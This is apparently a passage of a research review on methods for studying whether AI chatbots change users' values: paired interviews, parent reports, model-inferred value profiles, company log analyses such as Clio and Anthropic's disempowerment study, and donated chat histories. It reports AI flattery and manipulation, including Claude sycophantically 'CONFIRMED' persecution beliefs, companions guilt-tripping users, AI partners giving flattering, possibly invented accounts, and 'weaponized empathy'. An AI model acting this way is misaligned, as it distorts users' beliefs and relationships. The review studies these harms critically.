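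A joint interview can create the agreement it seems to record. Most of Campbell's couples struggled at first to name any rules they had about technology. Campbell argues that discussing their habits in front of a researcher may have made unspoken expectations explicit, and recommends a follow-up interview to see what changed. Ana and her mother could likewise leave the interview agreeing that the chatbot had come between them, although neither had thought so beforehand.

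For studying value change, it seems best to interview the two people separately first and then together, if both still want to. The separate interviews produce two accounts that neither person has adjusted to suit the other. The interviewer must then avoid revealing what one said in private, which is hard because even a pointed question can give it away. In a joint session, researchers cannot promise confidentiality, since each person hears the other. What people learn this way can damage the relationship. One manager in Szulc's study said she saw her colleague differently after learning how much he did for his own gain, and a wife who learns in an interview about her husband's AI lover has much more reason to be upset.

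### What a disagreement can reveal

Campbell asked couples whether they had ever discussed their expectations about digital communication. One husband, Connor, said he thought so, while his wife, Brooke, laughed and said she had been about to say no. One of them may have forgotten a conversation, or they may disagree about what counts as a discussion.

Disagreements about AI use could be similarly ambiguous. If Ana says she stopped going to the lunches in July and her mother says it was April, old text messages can probably settle the date. If they agree on the date, but Ana calls the change independence and her mother calls it coldness, both may be describing the same shift accurately. The interviewer can then ask each of them to describe a recent occasion when someone in the family needed help, and compare what Ana did. If her mother noticed no change, she may have had no way to see it.

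Agreement between two accounts can also mislead. If Ana told her mother in July that the chatbot had opened her eyes, and her mother repeats this to a researcher, the researcher has heard Ana's account twice. So it helps to ask the second person what they saw and when, before asking what they think the cause was.

The other person in a relationship can usually report that a user has changed more reliably than they can explain why. Ana's brother can say that she used to ring every week and now doesn't, but he wasn't there when she talked to the chatbot. Her mother also has a stake in the explanation, because blaming a chatbot for Ana's absence is less painful than blaming herself.

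### Few studies have both sides

Few studies of AI companions have collected both accounts. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) notes that direct comparisons of parents and adolescents are rare and that existing ones treat generative AI broadly. Campbell's interviews with couples were about phones and messaging, so they show how the method works with partners but not what a partner notices about AI use.

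*Exploring AI Companions Together* (Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a paired study of companions. Eleven mothers and their children, aged 13 to 15, spent four weeks trying out Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters. They began with activities the researchers had set, then explored the platform together as they chose. Finally, the teenagers used it alone, with daily family check-ins, before an exit interview.

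Watching their children in real time, the mothers saw skills that surprised and reassured them, and vulnerabilities that ordinary supervision would have missed. By the end, both parents and teenagers had changed their beliefs about AI companions, a kind of rethinking the joint activities were designed to encourage.

The study offers little evidence of how companions influence teenagers who use them in private. Only one of the 11 teenagers had used a companion before, and a 13-year-old will probably confide less in a chatbot with her mother nearby than when she is alone. Five of the original 16 families also dropped out because of the time involved. But since nearly all the teenagers were new to companions, researchers could follow families like these for a year and have two accounts of each child from before regular use began, which retrospective interviews can't provide.

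### What parents notice

Berkane and colleagues compared parents and teenagers on a larger scale, but without pairing them. They collected Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions from January 2023 to July 2026, with 1,489 posts from two forums for teenagers and 139 from six for parents. Human coders developed the codes, and a language model then applied them to all 1,628 posts.

| What the post discusses | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
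|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences reflect what parents can see from outside the conversation. Parents can notice hours of late-night use without reading any messages, and explicit messages stand out when they scan a chat log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend has neither of these signs and looks ordinary even to a parent who finds it. If they are right, parents will often miss the conversations in which a chatbot has the most opportunity to influence how a teenager thinks about other people.

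But researchers cannot tell from the posts what parents had seen. Parents tend to post when they have discovered something alarming and want advice. A mother who learns that her son talks to a chatbot about his friends may be relieved and post nothing. Interviewing her and her son separately would help to distinguish what she missed from what she noticed but did not think worth posting.

Some of the figures are also rough. The 5% for emotional support is based on seven posts, so even if we treat the posts as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 10%. That is still far below the teenagers' 27%, but the two groups were not describing the same children, and many of the parents' posts were about young children. The language model's labels for this benefit also matched those of human coders only moderately well.

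Even so, the comparison shows how the same change can look different to teenagers and parents. About 9% of posts in each group said that AI was replacing human contact. Teenagers described losing time and openness with friends, partners and parents, while parents mostly described a child who no longer confided in them. One parent came close to describing a change in values, worrying that their daughter was still learning what a relationship is and was learning all of it from a bot.

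A parent can also judge the conversations directly. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 11 people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 logs of their Character.AI chats. The researchers chose eight excerpts and discussed them with 26 parents and experts in developmental psychology, including five experts in a pilot. In the main study, each participant read four excerpts and commented aloud.

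Parents tended to react to single events, rating an excerpt as high risk as soon as it mentioned suicide or turned flirtatious. Experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. The experts' approach is better suited to studying value change, which is visible only when it persists, but it works poorly with excerpts. Yu and colleagues also linked to the full logs, though some would have taken 40 minutes to read.

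Parents also objected when a companion promoted values that conflicted with their family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behaviour or politics. A parent could be right that a young person's values had changed and still be wrong to call it manipulation. The researchers recruited the parents separately, through an online platform, so the parents were reading a stranger's chats. They could judge what a companion wrote, but could not know whether the young person later behaved differently at home.

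### Asking a model what a user values

Researchers have started to ask AI models for an account too, because the chatbot, unlike any relative, was present for every conversation. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) introduces a method for this, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), which tests how people respond when a model tells them what they value.

Twenty people in their twenties texted a chatbot called Day for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, rating from 1 to 6 how closely each of 57 descriptions matched them.

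In a long interview, participants then examined three things that AI had produced from this material:

- **A map of topics.** It showed what they had talked about, with the messages and reasoning behind each entry.
- **Answers in their voice.** A model answered questions such as whether a thriving society depends more on community or on individual freedom. It wrote one version from the chats, one from the questionnaire, one from random values and one meant to be the participant's opposite. Participants rated them without knowing which was which. On questions they had written themselves, the version based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for sounding like them, and the opposite averaged 2.27.
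- **A completed questionnaire.** The model filled in all 57 items on the participant's behalf and gave a reason for each answer.

By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, though only seven thought it could have them. But when participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the chart based on their own answers over the one based on the model's.

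The model's accuracy was also modest. Its ratings were within one point of the participant's 63.6% of the time, compared with 44% for two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6. For the value of developing one's own ideas, its ratings were within one point about 75% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.01, where 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. Most participants probably rated that value highly, so a model could come close by giving everyone much the same rating.

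Some of the model's reasoning was weak. It concluded that one man cared little about wealth partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. It also tended to assume that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. P6 had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up.

VAPT measures whether people recognise themselves in a model's account, not whether their values have changed. Researchers could adapt it by giving a model Ana's chats from January and from July separately. Yun and colleagues found that the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, roughly the two values Ana may have shifted between. If the model made the same error in both months, it would cancel out in the comparison, but errors caused by what Ana left out of her chats would not. Suppose her true rating for tradition stays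 at 5. In January she chats about her family and the model rates it 4, but in July she chats only about work and the model rates it 2. The comparison would show a large change in her values, although only the subject of her chats had changed.

### "Weaponized empathy"

When P6 read why the model had given national security a 2, he began to doubt his own answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The explanation was fluent, but the model had assumed he didn't care without any evidence. Other participants changed their minds for better reasons. P2, for example, realised from the model's answers that she had misread some of the questions.

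Yun and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this kind of influence through "weaponized empathy", their term for responses that sound caring and understanding but serve to steer people or extract information from them. A system could describe Ana's values accurately and use the trust this earned to keep her talking. Yun and colleagues argue that people are poorly equipped to notice, because text conversations lack facial expressions and tone of voice, and the system's objectives are hidden. They recommend that a model show its evidence and uncertainty, and give reasons for and against its conclusions.

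This is a warning about something the study did not observe. Day had no hidden aim, and nobody tested whether a system with one could use its knowledge of participants' values against them. But P6's reaction makes part of the mechanism believable, because a plausible explanation changed what he said about his own values within minutes.

Once participants have read a model's account of their values, what they say next is no longer independent of it. Researchers should therefore record participants' own accounts first, as Yun and colleagues did with the questionnaire, and treat any later revision as a possible effect of the model.

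### Two AI partners answer a journalist

A journalist can also interview the companion itself. For BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (2026), Amelia Tait sent questions to two people, who passed them on to their AI partners. One AI, Teddy, is a customised version of Claude whose partner is Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts. The other, Lani, runs on a platform that her partner Rob, a software engineer, wrote himself.

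Teddy and Lani both described changes in their partners. Teddy wrote that Vera had thought of herself as a waste of space when they met, and added, "I've watched her become softer with herself." Lani said that Rob used to deflect compliments and now accepts them. A researcher would be glad to hear such observations from a close friend, who might also describe an occasion when the change was obvious.

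Yet Teddy also said he has no continuous memory across conversations, and Vera uploads summaries of their relationship each time they talk. So he cannot have watched her change over seven months as a friend would. If his description of her earlier self came from the summaries, it is only as accurate as they are, and if it didn't, he may have made it up.

The answers were also very flattering. Thao Ha, a psychologist who studies young people's relationships, found them "overly positive", and Ryan Boyd, who studies the psychology of language, said the chatbots were building a case for the relationships. Teddy would probably have said that Vera had grown kinder to herself whether or not she had, so the statement is very weak evidence that she did. Users can also influence the answers. Rob has rewritten Lani's instructions to make her less flattering, and he sometimes tells her to give fewer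 compliments.

Vera is married and told the magazine that she still loves her husband. The article quotes Teddy at length but not her husband, who would be the better person to ask in a study of whether Vera has changed.

### Whether the relationship has two sides

One objection to interviewing the chatbot is that the relationship exists only in the user's head. Many writers call such relationships parasocial, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for the intimacy audiences feel with performers on screen. A viewer may feel close to a television host, but the host doesn't know the viewer exists and will say the same things whatever the viewer does.

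Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that the term does not fit chatbots. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, and the user's next message depends on that reply, so both affect where the conversation goes. Many systems also adapt to their users over time. Banks defines reciprocity as exchanges in which each side's contribution depends on the other's, which does not require both sides to be human or to have intentions.

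Banks considers three objections. The first is that the relationship is too unequal to be reciprocal, since a chatbot cannot refuse to take part. She replies that relationships between parents and children are unequal too. The second is that the chatbot is a kind of fiction, simulating thoughts and feelings that it lacks. She answers that users generally know they are talking to a machine, and that we cannot be certain about any other mind. The third is that users project feelings onto it. She points out that people do the same with their dogs, and that few would call that bond parasocial.

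Banks seems right about the structure of the exchange. Unlike a television host, a chatbot can answer Ana's complaint about her mother, and its answer can influence what Ana says next. The argument is less convincing if it is meant to show that the relationship resembles a friendship, because Banks's definition would also include a game against a chess program. Banks acknowledges that the definition is minimal and considers this a strength, since it avoids assumptions about what goes on inside a machine.

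A chatbot's later account of a relationship is not testimony, even if the relationship has two sides. When Ana's brother describes a phone call in March, he draws on a memory of the call, however faulty. A language model generates its answer from its training and whatever text it is given. If that text includes the March conversations, the model can give a useful reading of them, as the one in the VAPT study sometimes did, but anyone else with the log could check it. If the model has only a summary, its answer can be no better informed than the summary. If it has neither, its answer has no connection to the March conversations. Products that store memories of past chats fall in between, depending on what they store.

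A chatbot's statements about itself need even more caution. Day, the chatbot in the study by Yun and colleagues, told one participant that it wasn't an AI and another that it lived in the Pacific Northwest. It was playing the friend described in its instructions. An AI partner that says it is in love may also be playing a role, and its statement doesn't settle whether it is in love.

Banks's argument is a good reason to study the chatbot's side of the relationship, but the best evidence of that side is what the chatbot wrote at the time. Researchers can also check what both parties say later against a full log.

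If researchers do interview a chatbot, they can test whether its answers contain any information about the user. They could ask the same question in several new conversations, with and without the saved summaries, and then ask the opposite question. For example, if the chatbot has explained how Vera became kinder to herself, they could ask it in a new conversation how she became harder on herself. If it gives an equally confident account both times, researchers should disregard both.

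## Conversation logs analysed by the companies that hold them

The company that runs a chatbot usually has the original conversations, at least for a while. It may have what Ana wrote in January, before anyone knew she would stop going to the lunches. It may also have similar records for millions of people who would never volunteer for a study. Recall bias and reactivity are minor problems, as they are with old chats that users share themselves.

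People tell chatbots private things, for example about their families, that they did not mean for company staff to read. Some companies therefore use language models to analyse the chats, and researchers see only statistics and summaries that each cover many conversations.

### How Clio turns chats into summaries

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

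1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
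4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that still reveal something private.
5. Clio arranges the clusters into broad and narrow categories for analysts to browse.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

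Suppose Ana asks whether she is selfish for missing another lunch. The first model might summarise this as "user seeks reassurance about a family obligation", and the conversation would be grouped with thousands of similar ones. An analyst could learn how common such requests are but could not read Ana's conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. But judging whether a chat is changing how someone thinks about family is much harder than recognising that family is the topic.

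The privacy filters also remove some data that a study of value change needs. If a dozen people left a religion after long talks with Claude, as P3 did after talks with a companion, the filters might discard their cluster because it was too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that something never happens.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it looks for people who break its rules. It then skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff may read flagged conversations.

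### Three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential. This is a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did so. They also looked for signs of actualised disempowerment, meaning that such a distortion had occurred.

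| Kind of distortion | What it could look like for Ana | Conversations in which it had detectably taken hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot assures her that her mother secretly resents her | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | She asks whether she is a bad daughter and accepts the verdict | None |
| Action | She cancels lunch with a message the chatbot wrote, word for word | 0.018% |

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for example during a mental health crisis. These factors do not count as disempowerment by themselves, just as seeing a doctor as an authority does not disempower a patient.

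Sharma and colleagues, too, distinguish values from passing preferences, but a person's value judgement can be distorted without their values changing. If Claude convinces Ana that her mother is "toxic", Ana may care about family as much as before but conclude that her mother no longer deserves her loyalty. They also define disempowerment by comparing judgements with the person's own values, so the definition is hard to apply when the values themselves have changed.

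To save money, the study first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each from "none" to "severe" on the three distortions and four amplifying factors. If the potential for distortion was at least moderate, it also checked whether the distortion had occurred. Models then summarised and clustered the results.

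### Where the potential for distortion was highest

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

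Rates varied widely by topic. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.076%. Someone who talks to Claude about her family every evening faces a much higher risk than the overall average.

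When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by sycophantically agreeing with them, and rarely by making things up. In some of the worst conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" in response to users who believed that their relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation.

In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion, users asked questions like "am I wrong", and Claude passed judgement on them, their partners or their relatives. Users almost always sought these verdicts and rarely challenged them, but the conversations were more likely to stay at the same level than to escalate.

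It is unclear how much of this is manipulation. When a person asks for a verdict and Claude gives a confident one, it is not obvious that Claude has bypassed their judgement, although it may be exploiting a wish for reassurance. The AI companions in Chen and Hiniker's diary study are clearer examples of manipulation, because they made users feel guilty for leaving.

A reader would need the actual exchange to decide, and the cluster summaries do not include it. The short phrases they attribute to users are illustrations, not verbatim quotations. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that some summaries did not match the underlying transcripts perfectly. A screenshot from a diary study is therefore better evidence about a single conversation, although the log analysis better shows how common a pattern is.

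### Why the study found no distorted value judgement that had taken hold

Among 1.5 million conversations, the classifier found none in which a distorted value judgement had actually taken hold. This is the most important result in the table for the study of value change, but it offers little reassurance because the method could hardly have detected such a case.

The instructions required a single transcript to show that the user had adopted a value or moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, specifically because of the AI's influence. To count, Ana would have to accept Claude's view of family duty, live with it long enough to regret it, realise that Claude was responsible, and return to the same conversation to say so. People rarely do all of that in one chat. If she complained in a new conversation, the transcript given to the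 classifier would contain her regret but not the exchange that led to it.

A more complete change would be even harder to detect. If Ana came to rank independence above family and was happy about it, she would have nothing to regret. The instructions list clarity or relief about a new perspective as signs of legitimate moral development. They often are, but the classifier would therefore miss any influence thorough enough that the person approves of it.

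The rule for beliefs was much looser. A case counted if the user showed that they firmly believed something false because of the conversation, or had acted on it. Most users in the clusters of actualised reality distortion still believed what Claude had told them, so requiring regret here too would have removed most of those cases from the count.

Regret about actions can appear in a single conversation more easily than regret about values. Someone can send a message that Claude wrote, get an angry reply within minutes and tell Claude about it. The researchers found clusters of users who did something like this and felt the message had not sounded like them.

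The classifier for value judgements was also essentially untested. For beliefs and actions, Sharma and colleagues found a handful of real examples and adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched their own. They found no examples for value judgements, so nobody knows whether the classifier would recognise one.

A simple calculation shows how little the zero rules out. Suppose the method catches only one in every 1,000 conversations in which a distorted value judgement takes hold. If the sample contained 3,000 such conversations, the chance of detecting none of them would be:

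0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At that assumed detection rate, the true rate could be as high as 0.2% and the study would still have a small chance of finding nothing. If the detection rate is lower, the zero result is even less informative. Sharma and colleagues say their result is not evidence of absence.

The researchers also report a puzzling result from a separate set of conversations that users had rated, where those with an actualised value judgement distortion got fewer positive ratings than average. This implies that the classifier flagged at least some such conversations in that set, but the paper gives no count or example with the result.

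### How many flagged conversations are real cases

When a behaviour is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations truly have severe reality distortion potential. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest (its false-positive rate). These two error rates are assumptions, not figures from the paper. Among a million conversations:

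- 760 are real cases, and the classifier flags 684 of them.
- 999,240 are not, and the classifier flags about 500 of them.

The share of flagged conversations that are real cases is therefore:

684 ÷ (684 + 500) ≈ 58%

With a false-positive rate of 0.005%, the share would be 93%, but with a rate of 0.5% it would be only 12%.

The paper's 0.076% is actually the share of conversations that the classifier flagged, so the true rate may be different. With the same assumed error rates, it would be:

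(0.076% − 0.05%) ÷ (90% − 0.05%) ≈ 0.03%

A false-positive rate of 0.05% is plausible because the first model had already removed about 93% of conversations. It is equivalent to wrongly rating about one in 150 of the remaining conversations as severe.

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in total. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, which is sensible for testing whether a classifier recognises them but provides little evidence of how often it raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

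Even if all 50 conversations had been ordinary and the classifier had made no false alarms, its true false-positive rate could still have been as high as about 6%. At a rate of 0.05%, a person would expect to read about 2,000 ordinary conversations to find one mistake, and privacy makes reading that many difficult. The 50 conversations came from chats that users had submitted with feedback, and most users never submit feedback.

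The first model also wrongly discarded some conversations. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier labelled moderate or severe on at least one kind of distortion.

The results contained some visible errors, such as when the classifier meant to detect users treating AI as an authority also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Such errors affect exact rates more than large differences, such as the gap between conversations about relationships and those about software. But false positives could also be more common in conversations about relationships, where fiction, venting and sincere belief are harder to tell apart.

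### Why users approve, and why rates rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025.

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of these conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This was true of all three kinds of distortion. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false also got above-average ratings, while those in which users regretted an action got much lower ones.

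These ratings don't show that people want to be misled, because users were rating conversations that had often just agreed with them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced answer. Users also gave their ratings before seeing most of the consequences, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues found tentative signs that trust falls later. The pattern is still worrying, because a company that trains a model on immediate approval may reward this behaviour. Anthropic tested one of the models it uses to score answers during training on 360 invented prompts, and found that the scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

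The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the share rose gradually rather than jumping. Users were discussing personal topics more often, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the share rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started using it.

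The people who leave ratings may have changed as well. As Claude got better at coding, fewer people would have had reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. The overall approval rate rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, which fits this explanation, but the rise could also mean that Claude had become more helpful or more flattering.

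To find out whether people changed or different people arrived, researchers have to follow the same users over time.

### Following 12,000 Copilot users

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analyses conversation logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It covers 11,905 people who used Copilot between April and September 2024 and excludes anyone who had also used it in the previous three months, so most of the people studied were probably new users. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled roughly equal numbers of people who had used it on one day, two days and so on, up to 50 or more. A language model classified each conversation by purpose and topic.

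Across all Copilot users, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in six months, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. This might suggest that people were learning to do more with Copilot.

But when Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last, they found little change within individuals, typically about a third as much as in the population. Most of the population trend came from newer users, who behaved differently from the start. Heavy users were also already distinctive in their earliest conversations. The clearest change within individuals was that they settled into a routine, using Copilot for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of tasks and topics by the end.

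This makes it more plausible that new users account for some of the rise Sharma and colleagues observed, though Copilot users in 2024 may not have behaved like Claude users in 2025. It also shows that a trend in company statistics may not mean that a chatbot is changing its users.

The study does not show that users' values stayed the same. Hicke and Tomlinson measured features such as purpose, topic and sentence length. Ana could ask for the same kind of family advice in January and July, in sentences of the same length, even if the advice had changed what she cared about. An average could also stay the same if half of users came to care more about tradition and the other half more about independence. Most people in the study were using a search-like assistant for quick questions rather than confiding in a companion.

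Some of the labels were unreliable too. In a separate public set of conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson both judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, and they agreed only 62% of the time.

The study's design may be the most useful part for research on values. Microsoft linked each person's conversations under an anonymous code and published only figures that covered more than 200 people. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, but the Copilot study shows that a company can follow people over time without publishing anything about an individual.

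A company could use the same approach to look for value change. A model could find conversations in which a user faces a conflict between family and independence, and rate which side the user favours in the first month and again in the sixth. The company would publish the spread of individual changes as well as the average, and would need to compare that spread with how much people's ratings vary from week to week. This would detect changes that users were happy with, which the search for regret could not. It would miss values that people never mention to the chatbot, and it could not show that the chatbot caused the change. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT have paired log analysis with a randomised trial to get better evidence about causes.

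### The values that Claude expresses

Logs can also show what values a chatbot exposes people to. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values that Claude's answers expressed or implied, and the values that users stated outright.

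The researchers count anything that seems to guide an answer as a value, including "clarity" and "thoroughness", so their definition is much broader than the one in this report. They found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", which each appeared in about 23% of the conversations.

The less common values are more relevant to Ana. When people asked for relationship advice, Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". It rarely expressed "filial piety", or duty to one's parents, though it may have expressed similar ideas under other labels. If Ana talked to Claude about the Sunday lunches, she probably heard more about boundaries than about duty. That would help explain why she started using the word "boundaries", but it wouldn't show whether she had come to believe in them.

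Claude supported users' values in 43% of the conversations and resisted them in 5%. In another 7%, it acknowledged the user's concern but suggested a different way of looking at it. In many of the rest, users expressed no clear values. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues ask whether this mirroring is a sensible response to the user or sycophancy.

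They could not tell who had expressed a value first. If both Ana and Claude mention independence, either may be repeating the other's view. The order of messages could help settle this, but the researchers did not extract it. They also looked at a single week, so they could not see whether users later adopted values that Claude had introduced.

The share of conversations found to contain users' values also depends on the method. A model found at least one value in 45% of conversations when it listed the values users stated, but found users' values in 64% when it judged how Claude had responded to them. The difference is probably due to the two tasks' different instructions, but it is large for such a basic measurement.

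### A company studying its own product

As with its interviews, Anthropic has a commercial interest in what its two log studies find. It also used Claude to judge Claude, and a model may share the blind spots of the model it assesses. For example, if Claude rates advice about healthy boundaries as sensible, it may fail to flag cases where that advice pushes someone away from their family. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be biased towards finding helpful behaviour, but suggest that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own answers.

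Sharma and colleagues published several results that make Anthropic look bad, including the rise over the year and the high approval of potentially disempowering chats, which makes it less likely that they were trying to protect the company. Two of the four authors work elsewhere and supervised the project, although Sharma, who was at Anthropic, did all the experimental analysis. *Who's in Charge?* also appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, where outside reviewers could assess its reasoning but probably couldn't see the conversations it analysed.

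The company's interests may have more effect on which questions it asks and how it describes the answers. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the study that AI's influence on matters such as emotions and major life decisions is helpful "in the vast majority of cases", but Sharma and colleagues did not measure how often Claude helped people. A conversation without a detected risk may have been helpful, useless or harmful in a way the classifier missed. Outsiders also cannot know which analyses a company ran and chose not to publish.

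The lack of outside replication is a bigger problem than any of these. Other researchers can't simply rerun the analysis, because the conversations are private. Anthropic says that the analyses labs publish often address questions the labs chose themselves, and it has let three outside institutions run their own studies through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chats. Ideally, it would use judge models from more than one developer and have people check a large random sample of ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to the review. If the judges disagreed mainly about relationship advice, the 8% figure would need the most caution.

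## Chat histories that users donate or publish

Outside researchers can get around much of this secrecy by asking users for their conversations. In data donation, a person gives researchers their own platform data, often by downloading a whole chat history and uploading it to a study's website. Other users agree to have their chats published for anyone to analyse.

A donated history covers one person rather than millions, but it can contain everything Ana typed between January and July, and she has agreed to let researchers read it. Sharma and colleagues could look at only one transcript at a time. If Ana accepted a chatbot's verdict on her mother in March and regretted it in June, a researcher with her full history could read both conversations. The researcher could also compare them with her survey answers, or phone her to ask what happened in between.

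Reactivity is usually low, as with other old chats, but selection bias is a bigger problem because people will probably not accept a few dollars to share damaging chats, such as those that could end their marriage.

### From a download to a coded history

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Participants used a legal right of access to get copies of their data, and received $5 for donating their conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension to export Character.AI chats for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. Participants could delete sensitive passages on their own computers before uploading the chats.

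The next step is to remove personal details. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used software to find names, email addresses and phone numbers and replace them with invented ones. Substitute names keep the text readable, but each person needs the same one throughout, or readers will mistake one person for several. Such software also misses some personal details. The creators of WildChat, a public collection of chats, removed personal details automatically, but other researchers still found sensitive information in it, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

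When a user edits an old message or asks for another answer, ChatGPT's export file keeps both versions as branches. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation, which is reasonable for counting messages, but the discarded branches could be revealing in a study of value change. For example, if a user asked for a new answer four times and stopped when the chatbot told her to skip lunch, she was probably looking for permission to skip it.

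Nobody can closely read hundreds of thousands of messages, so researchers usually define a set of codes, have a language model apply them and check a sample by hand. The choice of model also affects privacy. Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o because OpenAI already had the chats. Zhang and colleagues used a model on their own server to summarise each session, then had GPT-4o classify the summaries.

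To trace one topic over time, an analyst would collect every conversation in which Ana mentions her family, sort the conversations by date and compare what she says about similar situations. Using only the most striking ones would have the same main weakness as using selected screenshots.

### How 300 people's use of ChatGPT changed

Each participant in the study by Karnam and colleagues had had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days. Together they donated 825,672 exchanges, each a user's message and the reply, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The trends are based on about 756,000 of these, from January 2023 to October 2025.

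The researchers measured the purpose of each conversation by its topic. Health was the most common topic (10.1%), followed by finance (9.4%), role-play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). Conversations with GPT-4o were about a third more likely to be about health than those with the older GPT-3.5, and half as likely to be about programming.

Participants also covered a wider range of topics over time. Karnam and colleagues measured this with Shannon diversity, which is usually calculated as:

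H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's conversations that are about topic *i*. Someone who divides their chats evenly among three topics scores 1.1, and someone who divides them among five scores 1.6. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. Heavier use may explain part of this, because a person with two chats in a month can't cover five topics.

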